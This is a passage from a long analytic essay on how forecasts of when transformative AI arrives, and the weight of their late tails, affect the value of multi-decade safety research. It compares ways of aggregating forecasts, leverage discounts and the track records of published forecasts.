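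Cooke also points out that the uncertainty in a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the two lognormal forecasters had medians of 13 and 14 years instead of 3 and 24, quantile averaging would give the same combined forecast, with an S(60) of 0.017. The linear pool's S(60) would fall from 0.048 to 0.017, because the forecasters would nearly agree. Someone who uses quantile averaging to estimate the value of slow research therefore leaves out the 21-year disagreement, which is much of the reason for being uncertain.

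The record in other fields is mixed. Taylor and Meng cite studies of electricity prices that favour each method and a study of wave heights that finds them about equal. They propose a compromise between the two, tuned on past forecasts. Another option is to narrow the linear pool with a beta distribution, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) does for survival functions. The combined survival function is

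S(t) = 1 − B(F(t)),

where F(t) is the linear pool's probability of arrival by year t and B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. With both parameters at 1, this is just the linear pool. With both at 2, the example's S(20) falls from 0.30 to 0.22 and its S(60) from 0.048 to 0.007.

Meteorologists can estimate α and β from thousands of past forecasts, but transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can estimate them for forecasts of its arrival date. Cooke's studies are probably the closest comparison, since they also relied on a few experts with limited feedback, and their results favour the linear pool. Even so, the linear pool's tail could be several times too heavy if the forecasters have independent evidence and aren't overconfident.

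### Averaging odds and the problem of tiny probabilities

Critics of the linear pool usually complain that it ignores differences between small probabilities. Adamczewski gives an example in which one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The average is 5.5%, and it falls only to 5.05% if the second expert says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. If the second expert has good evidence for such a low number, the combined forecast should reflect it.

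One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a case where averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds, beats averaging probabilities. Several experts watch the same evidence build up but stop watching at different, unknown times. Averaging log odds does better because those who watch longest tend to have the most extreme forecasts and the best information. The commenter adds that it has also consistently done better on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. If employees of AI companies give late arrival almost no chance because they have seen more of the evidence, that is a reason to average log odds.

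For forecasts decades ahead, however, those tiny probabilities often come from the choice of curve rather than from the forecaster's judgment. In the two-forecaster example, the early forecaster's S(60) is about 1 in 100,000 only because a lognormal with a median of 3 years and a sigma of 0.7 implies it. Nobody stated that number, and few people could defend it. If it were 1 in 100, the geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.1% to 3.2%, and the estimated value of a 60-year program would rise about thirtyfold. The linear pool would rise only from 4.8% to 5.3%.

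The post mainly objects that averaging odds can produce inconsistent probabilities. For example, suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is below 100%. The same inconsistency occurs with timelines. In the two-forecaster example, combining the odds of arrival between years 20 and 60 gives 5.6%, but subtracting the combined S(60) from the combined S(20) gives 6.6%.

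No rule for combining forecasts can be right in general if it uses only the final probabilities. In the post's example, two experts both say 25% after seeing independent evidence. If both started at 50%, each found 3-to-1 evidence against the event, and combining their evidence gives 10%. If both started at 10%, each found 3-to-1 evidence for it, and combining their evidence gives 50%.

Forecasters of transformative AI mostly see the same public evidence and disagree about which model of progress fits it. Their forecasts are therefore more like candidate models, one of which is roughly right, than independent pieces of evidence. This supports using the linear pool as a default, with less confidence for groups whose members have private information.

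### What aggregation does to the survey of AI researchers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is too large and varied for some of these rules to work. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because, for nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were practically 0% or 100%. Averaging dates also failed. Among people asked when there would be a 90% chance that AI could do every task, the median answer was 50 years, but the mean was 457,000 years because the data recorded "never" as 100 million years.

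That left the linear pool, which earlier analyses had used, and the median. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same answer whether applied to the probabilities or the dates, but had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

The median always gave later dates than the linear pool at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. The spread of opinion explains why. Adamczewski combines the questions about tasks and occupations and finds that the median respondent gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents ranges from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of that spread comes from the wording of the questions rather than disagreement about AI.

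These quartiles limit the values the linear pool can take. For a program due in 2103, a quarter of respondents give at least a 75% chance of finishing in time, and another quarter give between 20% and 75%. Even if everyone else gives zero, the average is at least (75% + 20%) / 4, or about 24%. By the same method, it can't exceed about 49%. So a program worth 20% of V to the median respondent is worth between 24% and 49% of V under the linear pool. For a program due in 2048, the linear pool gives a lower chance than the median respondent does, between 55% and just under 80% compared with 80%.

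Opinion about occupations was even more divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. With a split like that, the median can jump between clusters when a few people change their minds. If six of ten forecasters give a 40-year program a 1% chance of finishing in time and four give it 40%, the median is 1% and the linear pool is 16.6%. If two people switch from 1% to 40%, the median becomes 40% and the linear pool becomes 24.4%. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it's a poor way to value a program whose prospects depend on which cluster is right.

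### Who belongs in the pool

Because the linear pool gives each member a fixed share, adding people changes the result even if they contribute nothing new. Suppose three colleagues of the early forecaster join the pool, all with the same forecast as the early forecaster. With five equally weighted members, S(20) falls from 0.30 to 0.12. It's better to assign a weight to each group or line of argument first, then divide that weight among its members.

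In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues for including forecasters who disagree, because they come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. He looks at 2023 forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable choice. A mixture is a linear pool, so it would keep Erdil's late dates in the tail. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier, which is some evidence that each had been missing something.

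Ryan Greenblatt replied that deferring to other experts didn't much change Greenblatt's own forecast, which was about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Greenblatt thought the arguments for this forecast were good but not clear-cut. Deferring would widen the forecast a bit and make its median later, but would also raise the chance of very early automation.

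Both can be right, because giving a little weight to other forecasters, like a little doubt about one's own approach, can change the tail a lot while barely moving the median. S(20) depends on which curve is fitted to Greenblatt's two probabilities. A Weibull curve gives 2% and a log-logistic curve gives 10%. The LEAP expert panel's answers imply about 67% for a program due at the end of 2046. The table shows the linear pool of Greenblatt's forecast and the panel's as the panel's weight rises. For illustration, it treats the two forecasts as being about the same event.

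| Weight on the panel | S(20) with the Weibull curve | S(20) with the log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 8% | 16% |
| 25% | 18% | 24% |
| 50% | 34% | 39% |

Giving the panel 10% weight moves the median from 5 years to at most 5.8, even if the panel assigns no probability to arrival before then. A 20-year program becomes more than four times as valuable under the Weibull curve and about one and a half times as valuable under the log-logistic. At 50% weight, the program's value depends almost entirely on the panel's forecast, and the choice between the two curves hardly matters. The panel's dates are probably somewhat late for transformative AI, so the true increases are likely to be smaller.

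Deference can also cause the same opinion to be counted several times. Greenblatt usually states probabilities closer to a forecast without deference, to avoid cascades in which people defer to forecasts that already include deference. If five people each give the panel half the weight in their own forecasts, and a funder then pools those five forecasts and the panel's with equal weights, the panel has 58% of the total weight rather than the sixth it appears to have.

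A funder could instead set the weights by past performance. Cooke compares pools weighted by experts' accuracy and informativeness on test questions with equally weighted pools. The performance-based pools had the best combined score in 40 of the 49 studies, though Cooke scored them on the same questions used to set the weights. AI forecasters could answer test questions about the next year or two, and recent progress would probably shift weight away from people who expected it to be slow. If recent events were three times as likely under Greenblatt's view as under the panel's, a 25% weight on the panel would fall to 10%, and the pooled S(20) would drop from 18–24% to 8–16%.

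That adjustment assumes that people who predict the next two years well also know more about the 2040s. They may just be better at extrapolating current trends, which is little help in judging whether those trends will run into an obstacle that takes decades to overcome.

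## How much a late-arrival world should count

The calculations so far have treated a program that finishes in time as worth V, whether transformative AI arrives in year 21 or year 80. But if AI takes 80 years, many other people will have had time to solve the same problem, and a program that started today may make little difference. Leverage is how much a unit of work improves the outcome in worlds where AI arrives at a given time. If L(t) is the leverage for arrival in year t, relative to 1 for arrival in the next few years, then

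value = V × Σ p(t) × L(t),

where p(t) is the probability of arrival in year t and the sum covers every year after the program finishes. If L is always 1 and AI is certain to arrive eventually, the sum is just S(r), as before.

For example, suppose leverage is 0.5 for arrivals between years 20 and 30, 0.2 between years 30 and 40, and 0.1 after that. The long-tailed forecast with a median of 8 years gives those periods probabilities of 8.7%, 3.9% and 5.4%. A 20-year program is then worth 5.7% of V (0.5 × 8.7% + 0.2 × 3.9% + 0.1 × 5.4%) instead of 18%. The table applies the same leverage to the other forecasts with that median.

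| Forecast | Value with constant leverage, S(20) | Value with falling leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Long tail | 18% | 5.7% |
| Two peaks | 35% | 13.4% |
| Falling yearly chance | 35% | 7.8% |

If leverage falls with time, the program's value depends on when the late arrivals happen as well as on S(20). The last two forecasts give the program the same chance of finishing in time, but it is worth 1.7 times as much under the two-peak forecast as under a constant 3% yearly chance. The second peak puts most of the late arrivals soon after year 20, when leverage is still fairly high, while the constant chance spreads them over many decades.

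### Why leverage might fall or rise

The simplest reason for leverage to fall is that more people will be working on the problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and fits a growth rate of 21% a year. At that rate the field would be ten times as large in 12 years and 45 times as large in 20, though few fields grow that fast for so long. Governments and companies would also have more time to notice the problem and spend money on it.

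People also know less about what will help in a distant world. Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* calls this "nearsightedness". Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, then discover that another kind mattered more or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

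Ord thought the opposite about work that helps a field grow, which could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of other people's work. His later essay for Forethought gives an example from his own career. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined.

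Research that has to happen in sequence is another reason to start early. *A note about differential technological development* uses a toy model in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, but the other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AI is 26 years away, the research can finish in time if it starts now, but not if it starts in two years. Ord had listed the same consideration, which he called "serial depth", but was less certain of it than of his others. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

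### Cotton-Barratt's two models

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI arriving "later", in 20 to 70 years. The 20-year boundary happens to be the dividing line for a 20-year program as well.

In both models, the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. This assumption is reasonable when nobody knows whether the problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, because each doubling of the work then adds roughly the same chance of success. An extra researcher-year therefore adds a tenth as much to that chance if the field will do ten times as much work in total.

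In the first model, today's work has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of a little extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (w_later / w_soon).

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and w is the total work it will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. Their median ratios for p, n and w were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought later arrival was four or five times as likely, but by their estimates direct work on the soon problem was still about three times as valuable, because the later problem would receive ten times as much work.

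The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If somebody increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is in year 10 or year 60, so future work drops out of the formula. Only h, the work done so far, remains:

(p_soon / p_later) × (h_later / h_soon) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

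Work that makes the field grow is therefore about 50% more valuable when it targets later AI. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The probabilities in both models are now out of date. The long-tailed forecast above gives about an 82% chance of arrival within 20 years and 16% between years 20 and 70, a ratio of about 5, compared with 0.22 in the models. With the other inputs unchanged, the soon problem comes out ahead by a factor of about 75 in the first model and 15 in the second. The LEAP expert panel's dates are much later, but linear interpolation between them still gives a ratio of 0.73, which puts the soon problem ahead by factors of 11 and 2.2.

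The other inputs are also out of date. In 2015, the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the soon one. If today's field has done more than five times as much work on the soon problem as on the later one, the second model favours later AI again, even under the long-tailed forecast. The method of estimating probability, relevance and total work separately is still worth keeping.

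Uncertainty about w could greatly reduce that method's discount on late worlds because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, the model requires the average of 1/w, not the average of w. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a 2020 discussion that Daniel Kokotajlo started, one answer suggests that very long timelines could be neglected as well as short ones, because an AI winter might discredit people who had warned about AI. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to receive 19 times as much work as the soon one (w = 19) or, after such a winter, the same amount (w = 1). The average of w is 10, which would imply a tenfold discount, but the average of 1/w is (1/19 + 1) / 2, or 0.53, so the discount is only 1.9-fold.

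As Cotton-Barratt warns, the assumption of logarithmic returns matters just as much. If the value of extra work fell only with the square root of total work, ten times as much total work would divide that value by 3.2. The first model's 3.3 would then become 1.0, and the two problems would be equally good targets.

### The debate in 2026

Ord argues in a 2026 essay for Forethought that people working on AI risk probably neglect projects that take five years or more. One example is the five-year book that keeps 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. He also says that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this is sometimes a stronger reason for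 immediate work than the risk of finishing too late.

Ord's argument is weaker for a 20-year program. The dates in his forecast put S(20) between 10% and 50%, so the program would need to be two to ten times as good as a fast alternative, even before any discount for leverage. Some programs may be that good, but the book example doesn't show that they are.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines. Besides neglectedness, Greenblatt gave three reasons why early worlds offer more leverage:

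- Less will have changed, so it is easier to design work that fits the situation.
- Early arrival is riskier, and most interventions do more good in riskier worlds.
- People probably think and work better when a problem feels close and concrete.

Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early worlds to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true in practice.

The claim about risk depends on how bad the early worlds are. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to be in unusually early worlds, but someone who thinks it is very likely might do better to work on late worlds, which have more chance of success. If a program multiplies the odds of success by a small fixed factor, its effect is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance of success without it. The program does about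 five times as much good in early worlds as in late ones if q is 50% in early worlds and 95% in late ones, but this ratio is reversed if q is 5% in early worlds and 50% in late ones.

*Timelines to what?*, a post in the newsletter of the funder Coefficient Giving, weights worlds by when people will make the most important decisions about AI. It cites Greenblatt's rough estimate that 15% of that importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. To account for leverage, it then triples the weight of the first period and divides the weight of the last by three. After rescaling to 100%, the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

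The leverage weights reverse the conclusion of the post's example, a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the weights, the student gives up the 15% of importance that falls before 2029 and gains 40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036, or 18%. With them, the student gives up 44% and gains 17%. The weights imply a ninefold difference between the earliest and latest worlds, but they were crudely adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the post says they may be totally wrong.

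Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is the most detailed analysis. It compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of reducing the risk of AI takeover is the size of the reduction multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of that future by multiplying four probabilities: that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, empowers people with good enough values, and avoids later failures of moral reflection or compromise. Taylor's estimates for 2045 are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to 0.157 (the published figure is 0.14).

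| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.042 |

On these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world, or 1.6 to 1.8 points in the 2045 world. The 2027 world is valued below the 2035 world mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and the 2045 world mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence. MacAskill and Taylor are not confident in these numbers, and say that repeating the exercise on another day could have ranked 2027 first.

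In the note's analysis, which timeline to prioritize depends on the resource and the goal. Researchers and policymakers who can start on takeover risk immediately should probably focus on short timelines, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, and a slower transition might let them pay for large numbers of AIs that do research and that humans could still control. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, 2045 looks best, because their work only matters if no takeover happens, which is more likely on longer timelines, according to the note.

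### Which of these arguments apply to slow research?

A 20-year program that starts now finishes at the end of 2046, a year after the latest Forethought scenario. The advice to focus on short timelines is therefore a reason to choose different work, since following it can't improve a slow program. The estimates of how good the future would be hardly count against the program because, going by the table, the 2045 world is worth at most a quarter less than the 2027 one. A discount close to tenfold would have to come mostly from other people's work or from poor foresight.

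Poor foresight is a serious problem for technical research. *Timelines to what?* notes in a footnote that a master's degree is fairly flexible, while research aimed at long timelines is at a disadvantage both because more people will work on the problem later and because the researchers have to guess what AI development will look like. How much they have to guess depends on the research program. A study of one model's internal structure could be obsolete within a few years, but a theorem about what makes something an agent doesn't depend on which company or country is ahead, though it could still address the wrong question.

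The argument from a growing field is weaker than it looks because growth is uneven. Of the 604 people in the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dataset, only 8 work at organisations classified under agent foundations, the theoretical study of agency. If the field grows tenfold by adding people who test language models, slow theoretical research will be about as neglected as before.

Even if more theorists do arrive, they may not be able to make up for a late start. Doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it is implausible that enough research effort at one time could advance technology arbitrarily quickly. So the right question about a slow program is when somebody else would otherwise start it. If they would start d years from now and also need r years, starting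 today helps only if AI arrives between years r and r + d:

value = V × (S(r) − S(r + d)).

This equals the loss from waiting d years. For a 20-year program under the long-tailed forecast, a six-year gap therefore leaves 6% of V instead of 18%, a threefold discount. To justify a tenfold discount, the replacement would have to start within about a year and a half under either the long-tailed or the two-peaked forecast.

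The best argument for a large discount seems to be that AI could shorten the replacement's 20 years. Late worlds may include many years in which AI is a capable research assistant but not yet transformative. With that help, a program that started years from now could still finish before transformative AI arrives, in which case today's work would add nothing.

It's unclear whether AI will help that much with the slow part. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and suggests that this research could help automate the more conceptual kind safely. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating technical execution but can't yet judge whether a formal question captures the original concern, and that this was unlikely to change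 within 18 months of March 2026. That is some reason to do conceptual work now, but a forecast that runs to late 2027 is weak evidence about which tasks will still need humans in the 2040s.

Slow research is also an exception to Delaney's argument from option value. If AI turns out to be further away than expected, people who prepared for short timelines usually have time to change plans. But if a research program takes 20 years, changing plans can't recover the years they lost by not starting it earlier.

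### When a tenfold discount cancels a fat tail

Suppose a funder can choose between a 20-year program and a quick project worth 2% of V under any of these forecasts. The table shows the 20-year program's value, also as a percentage of V.

| Discount on late worlds | Thin tail | Long tail | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 18% | 35% |
| Threefold | 0.4% | 6% | 12% |
| Tenfold | 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
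| Replacement starts in six years | 1.2% | 6% | 15% |

Without a discount, changing from the thin-tailed forecast to the long-tailed one makes the slow program about 14 times as valuable, and it easily beats the quick project. With a tenfold discount, the slow program's value under the long-tailed forecast falls to 1.8%, again less than the quick project's. The long tail still makes the slow program about 14 times as valuable, but the discount doesn't reduce the quick project's value.

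A tenfold discount doesn't cancel the gain under the two-peaked forecast, where the slow program is still worth 3.5%, and a threefold discount doesn't cancel it under the long-tailed forecast. Compounding could also offset the discount. If a program's contribution grows by 12% a year, perhaps because its students train students of their own, it will be about ten times as large after 20 years. Only growth that wouldn't have happened otherwise counts, and papers that nobody builds on produce little of it.

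The discount also matters less if AI systems can take up unfinished research, as Vladimir Nesov argued. If an unfinished program keeps a tenth of its value when AI arrives early, and a finished one has a tenth of the usual leverage when AI arrives late, the total is

0.1 × (1 − S(20)) + 0.1 × S(20) = 0.1.

The program is worth 10% of V under all three forecasts, five times as much as the quick project, so the differences in their tails don't affect its value. But this estimate assumes that somebody directs AI systems to continue the research. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, warned that this probably won't happen if the leaders of AI companies don't respect the agenda. John Wentworth replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models instead. If nobody continues the research, the program has no value in early worlds, and it is again worth 1.8% of V under the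 long-tailed forecast.

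## Setting bounds when forecasts leave the tail open

Many forecasters publish only two or three dates. Even without a fitted curve, those dates put bounds on the value of slow research, because the probability that AI hasn't yet arrived (the survival function) can't rise over time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by year 8 and 90% by year 30. The chance that it hasn't arrived is then between 10% and 50% at any time between those years, and between 0% and 10% afterward. So a 20-year program has a 10% to 50% chance of finishing in time, and a 40-year program has at most a 10% chance.

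An uncertain maturation time requires averaging each limit over the possible times, as with S. A program equally likely to take 20 or 40 years is worth at least (0.10 + 0) / 2, or 5% of V, and at most (0.50 + 0.10) / 2, or 30% of V.

The loss from delay is harder to estimate. Starting a 20-year program six years late moves its finish to year 26. The forecaster puts a 40% probability on arrival between years 8 and 30, and all or none of that probability could fall between years 20 and 26. The loss from waiting could therefore be anywhere from zero to 40% of V.

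### Ord's dates, with and without an extra assumption

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within 3 years, 20% within 5, 50% by 2038 and 90% within 100 years. A 5-year program then has a 0.80 probability of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and an 8-year program has a probability between 0.50 and 0.80. For any program that takes from 12 to 100 years, the range is the same, 0.10 to 0.50. Based on these estimates alone, a 95-year program could have almost as good a chance as a 15-year one.

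Hardly anyone believes that, and the mild assumption that the probability per year keeps falling from year 5 onward is enough to rule it out. Ord's answers average 5 percentage points of probability a year between years 3 and 5, 4.3 points a year between years 5 and 12, and less than half a point a year after that. Under that assumption, no year after year 12 can have more than 4.3 points, so S(20) is at least 0.50 − 8 × 0.043, or 0.16. The latest arrivals the assumption allows are spread evenly over the 88 years from year 12 to year 100, which makes S(20) at most 0.46 and S(60) at most 0.28.

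If the forecaster with the 8-year median assumes that the probability per year falls from year 8 onward, the upper limit on S(20) drops from 0.50 to 0.28, while the lower limit stays at 0.10. This assumption rules out a second peak, so someone who expects a later breakthrough around a particular date has to use the wider range.

### Small errors in the tail, large errors in the value

Because value is V × S(r), a relative error in S(r) causes an equal relative error in the value. If one forecaster leaves a 1% chance that AI takes more than 40 years and another leaves 3%, a 40-year program is worth three times as much to the second. They might never notice the disagreement, since both would say that AI will almost certainly arrive within 40 years.

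The value of a three-year program hardly changes. Suppose the first forecaster's S(3) is 85%. If the second forecaster's two extra points come proportionally from all the earlier years, S(3) rises to 85.3%. Even if both points come from the first three years, S(3) is 87%, and the program's value rises by 2.4%.

Valuing the 40-year program therefore takes a much more precise forecast than valuing the three-year program. To value the three-year program to within 20%, a funder has to know S(3) to within 17 percentage points. For the 40-year program, with S(40) at 1%, the funder has to know S(40) to within 0.2 points, and few people can honestly claim to know anything about the 2060s that precisely.

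### The break-even tail mass

Often a funder doesn't need the exact value, only whether the slow program beats the best faster alternative. The break-even tail mass is the probability of late arrival at which the two are worth the same. If the slow program pays A units when it finishes in time and the alternative pays B units for certain, then

break-even tail mass = B / A.

Suppose a 20-year program is worth 5 units if it finishes in time, and the alternative is certain to yield 1 unit. The program is the better choice only if its probability of finishing in time, S(20), exceeds 0.20. The smooth curves fitted earlier to the 8-year and 30-year dates give S(20) as 0.203 (Weibull), 0.187 (lognormal) and 0.179 (log-logistic), so the program's expected value is 1.02, 0.94 or 0.90 units. An analyst could therefore reverse the recommendation by switching curves, without any new information about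 AI.

In that case the reversal matters little. The two options are almost equally good near the break-even, and choosing the wrong one loses at most about a tenth of a unit under any of the three curves. The funder should worry more about the wider range, because the slow program is worth between 0.5 and 2.5 units when S(20) can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

The "sure" unit is also uncertain if the alternative takes three years, because AI might arrive before then. The break-even then falls to S(3) / 5. S(3) is 0.75, 0.83 and 0.84 on the three curves, which gives break-evens of 0.15, 0.17 and 0.17. All three curves now favour the slow program.

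Sometimes the stated dates are enough to show which option is better, without choosing a curve. If S(20) is at least 0.10, a program that yields more than ten times as much as the alternative is better under every curve. If S(20) is at most 0.50, a program that yields less than twice as much is always worse. Discounting for lower leverage in late worlds can also resolve a comparison that the dates alone leave undecided. If the discount cuts the program's yield from 5 units to 1.67, the break-even S(20) rises to 0.60, which is above the highest value consistent with the forecaster's dates.

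The table applies this to three forecasts and a program due at the end of 2046. For Daniel Kokotajlo, it uses the early 2026 figures that Forethought reports, with 24% left for January 2037 or later and a 90% date after 2050. For the LEAP expert panel, it uses the unconditional figures of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

| Forecast | Range for S(20) | Slow program always wins if it pays more than | Always loses if it pays less than |
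|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.10–0.50 | 10 times the alternative | 2 times |
| Kokotajlo | 0.10–0.24 | 10 times | 4.2 times |
| LEAP experts | 0.60–0.80 | 1.7 times | 1.25 times |

Whether the five-unit program wins is undecided under Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, but it wins easily under the panel's. A funder who averages the probabilities from Kokotajlo's forecast and the panel's doesn't have to settle the open tail of either one. Even at the bottom of both ranges, a 20% weight on the panel brings S(20) up to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.20. (If the panel's entire 20% for "not before 2100" means "never" and so doesn't count, the required weight is a third.) The funder then has to decide whether the panel deserves a fifth of the weight, which people can at least debate.

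### Why the next few years won't settle the tail

Two forecasters could agree about every year until 2041, when each has 20% of the probability left, but disagree about how much of it falls after 2046. If one leaves 5% and the other 15%, a 20-year program ending in 2046 is worth three times as much to the second. The absence of transformative AI up to 2041 can't by itself favour either forecaster, because they gave it the same probability.

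Transformative AI will arrive only once, and even many repeated cases would do little to test a small probability. Suppose one forecaster gave each of 100 comparable technologies a 1% chance of arriving very late, another gave each a 3% chance, and three did arrive very late. The evidence would favour the second forecaster by only 3³ × (0.97 / 0.99)⁹⁷, or about 3.7 to 1.

People therefore look at existing forecasting records, which cover the short term. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. The median forecast was close on several benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was too low, at 62% against a result of 82%. The median respondent also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized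 revenue, but they reached $30.4 billion.

Epoch AI then split the respondents by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who said after 2030 did slightly better than those who said 2030 or earlier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

That tie supports only limited conclusions. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of the "long" group had timelines that would have been called optimistic ten years ago. At most about 42 people expected them after 2040. The survey also doesn't show whether a respondent put a 5% or a 30% chance on arrival after 2045.

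More fundamentally, a good short-term record might not transfer because two people can make the same forecast for next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about timelines. Those scores then won't help us judge whose timeline is better. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the distance remaining. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that AGI is decades away.

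Todd compared a wider range of forecasters' predictions with actual progress in the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. Todd also underestimated progress as a member of the LEAP panel, where he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

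The largest miss was a forecast that set the date too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

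This shows that experts can be wrong by decades about late dates, which is some reason to move forecasts earlier, though it is hard to say by how much. On that question, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the answers of the panel's most and least confident quarters as 81% and 30%, so by Bayes' rule this result alone shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2.7. The early date is probably stronger evidence than that, but these answers don't include a probability for 2026. And a person who was wrong about mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, could still be right that messier work will take much longer. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

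Early success can refute a forecast of late arrival decades ahead of time, as it did in mathematics, but nobody can confirm one until the forecast date comes. Any such forecasts resolved so far will therefore be those that predicted arrival too late.

Older records are more mixed. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as those for compute and academic publishing. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These were 38 of the 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters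 get right and wrong*, and they covered subjects as varied as bioweapons and renewable energy. Their similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer one group's late dates to the other's.

Todd's rule for company leaders shows the risk of extrapolating from a short record. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it would have worked well to assume six to 18 months. In February 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030. Multiplying that wait by one to three would put the outer limit between 2030 and about 2042, so a program due in 2046 would have practically no chance of finishing in time. But the multiplier comes from forecasts of months, and nothing in the record suggests that it holds for a trend that might break in the 2030s.

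### Reporting a range, or asking about the date itself

If the tail stays uncertain, published estimates should at least show that uncertainty. Adamczewski recommends against reducing the survey of AI researchers to a single median year. Even a very short summary should give two dates, such as 2048 and 2103, the median respondent's 20% and 80% points for full automation. With those dates, a reader whose program is due in 2066 can tell that S is between 0.20 and 0.80, which they couldn't learn from the median alone.

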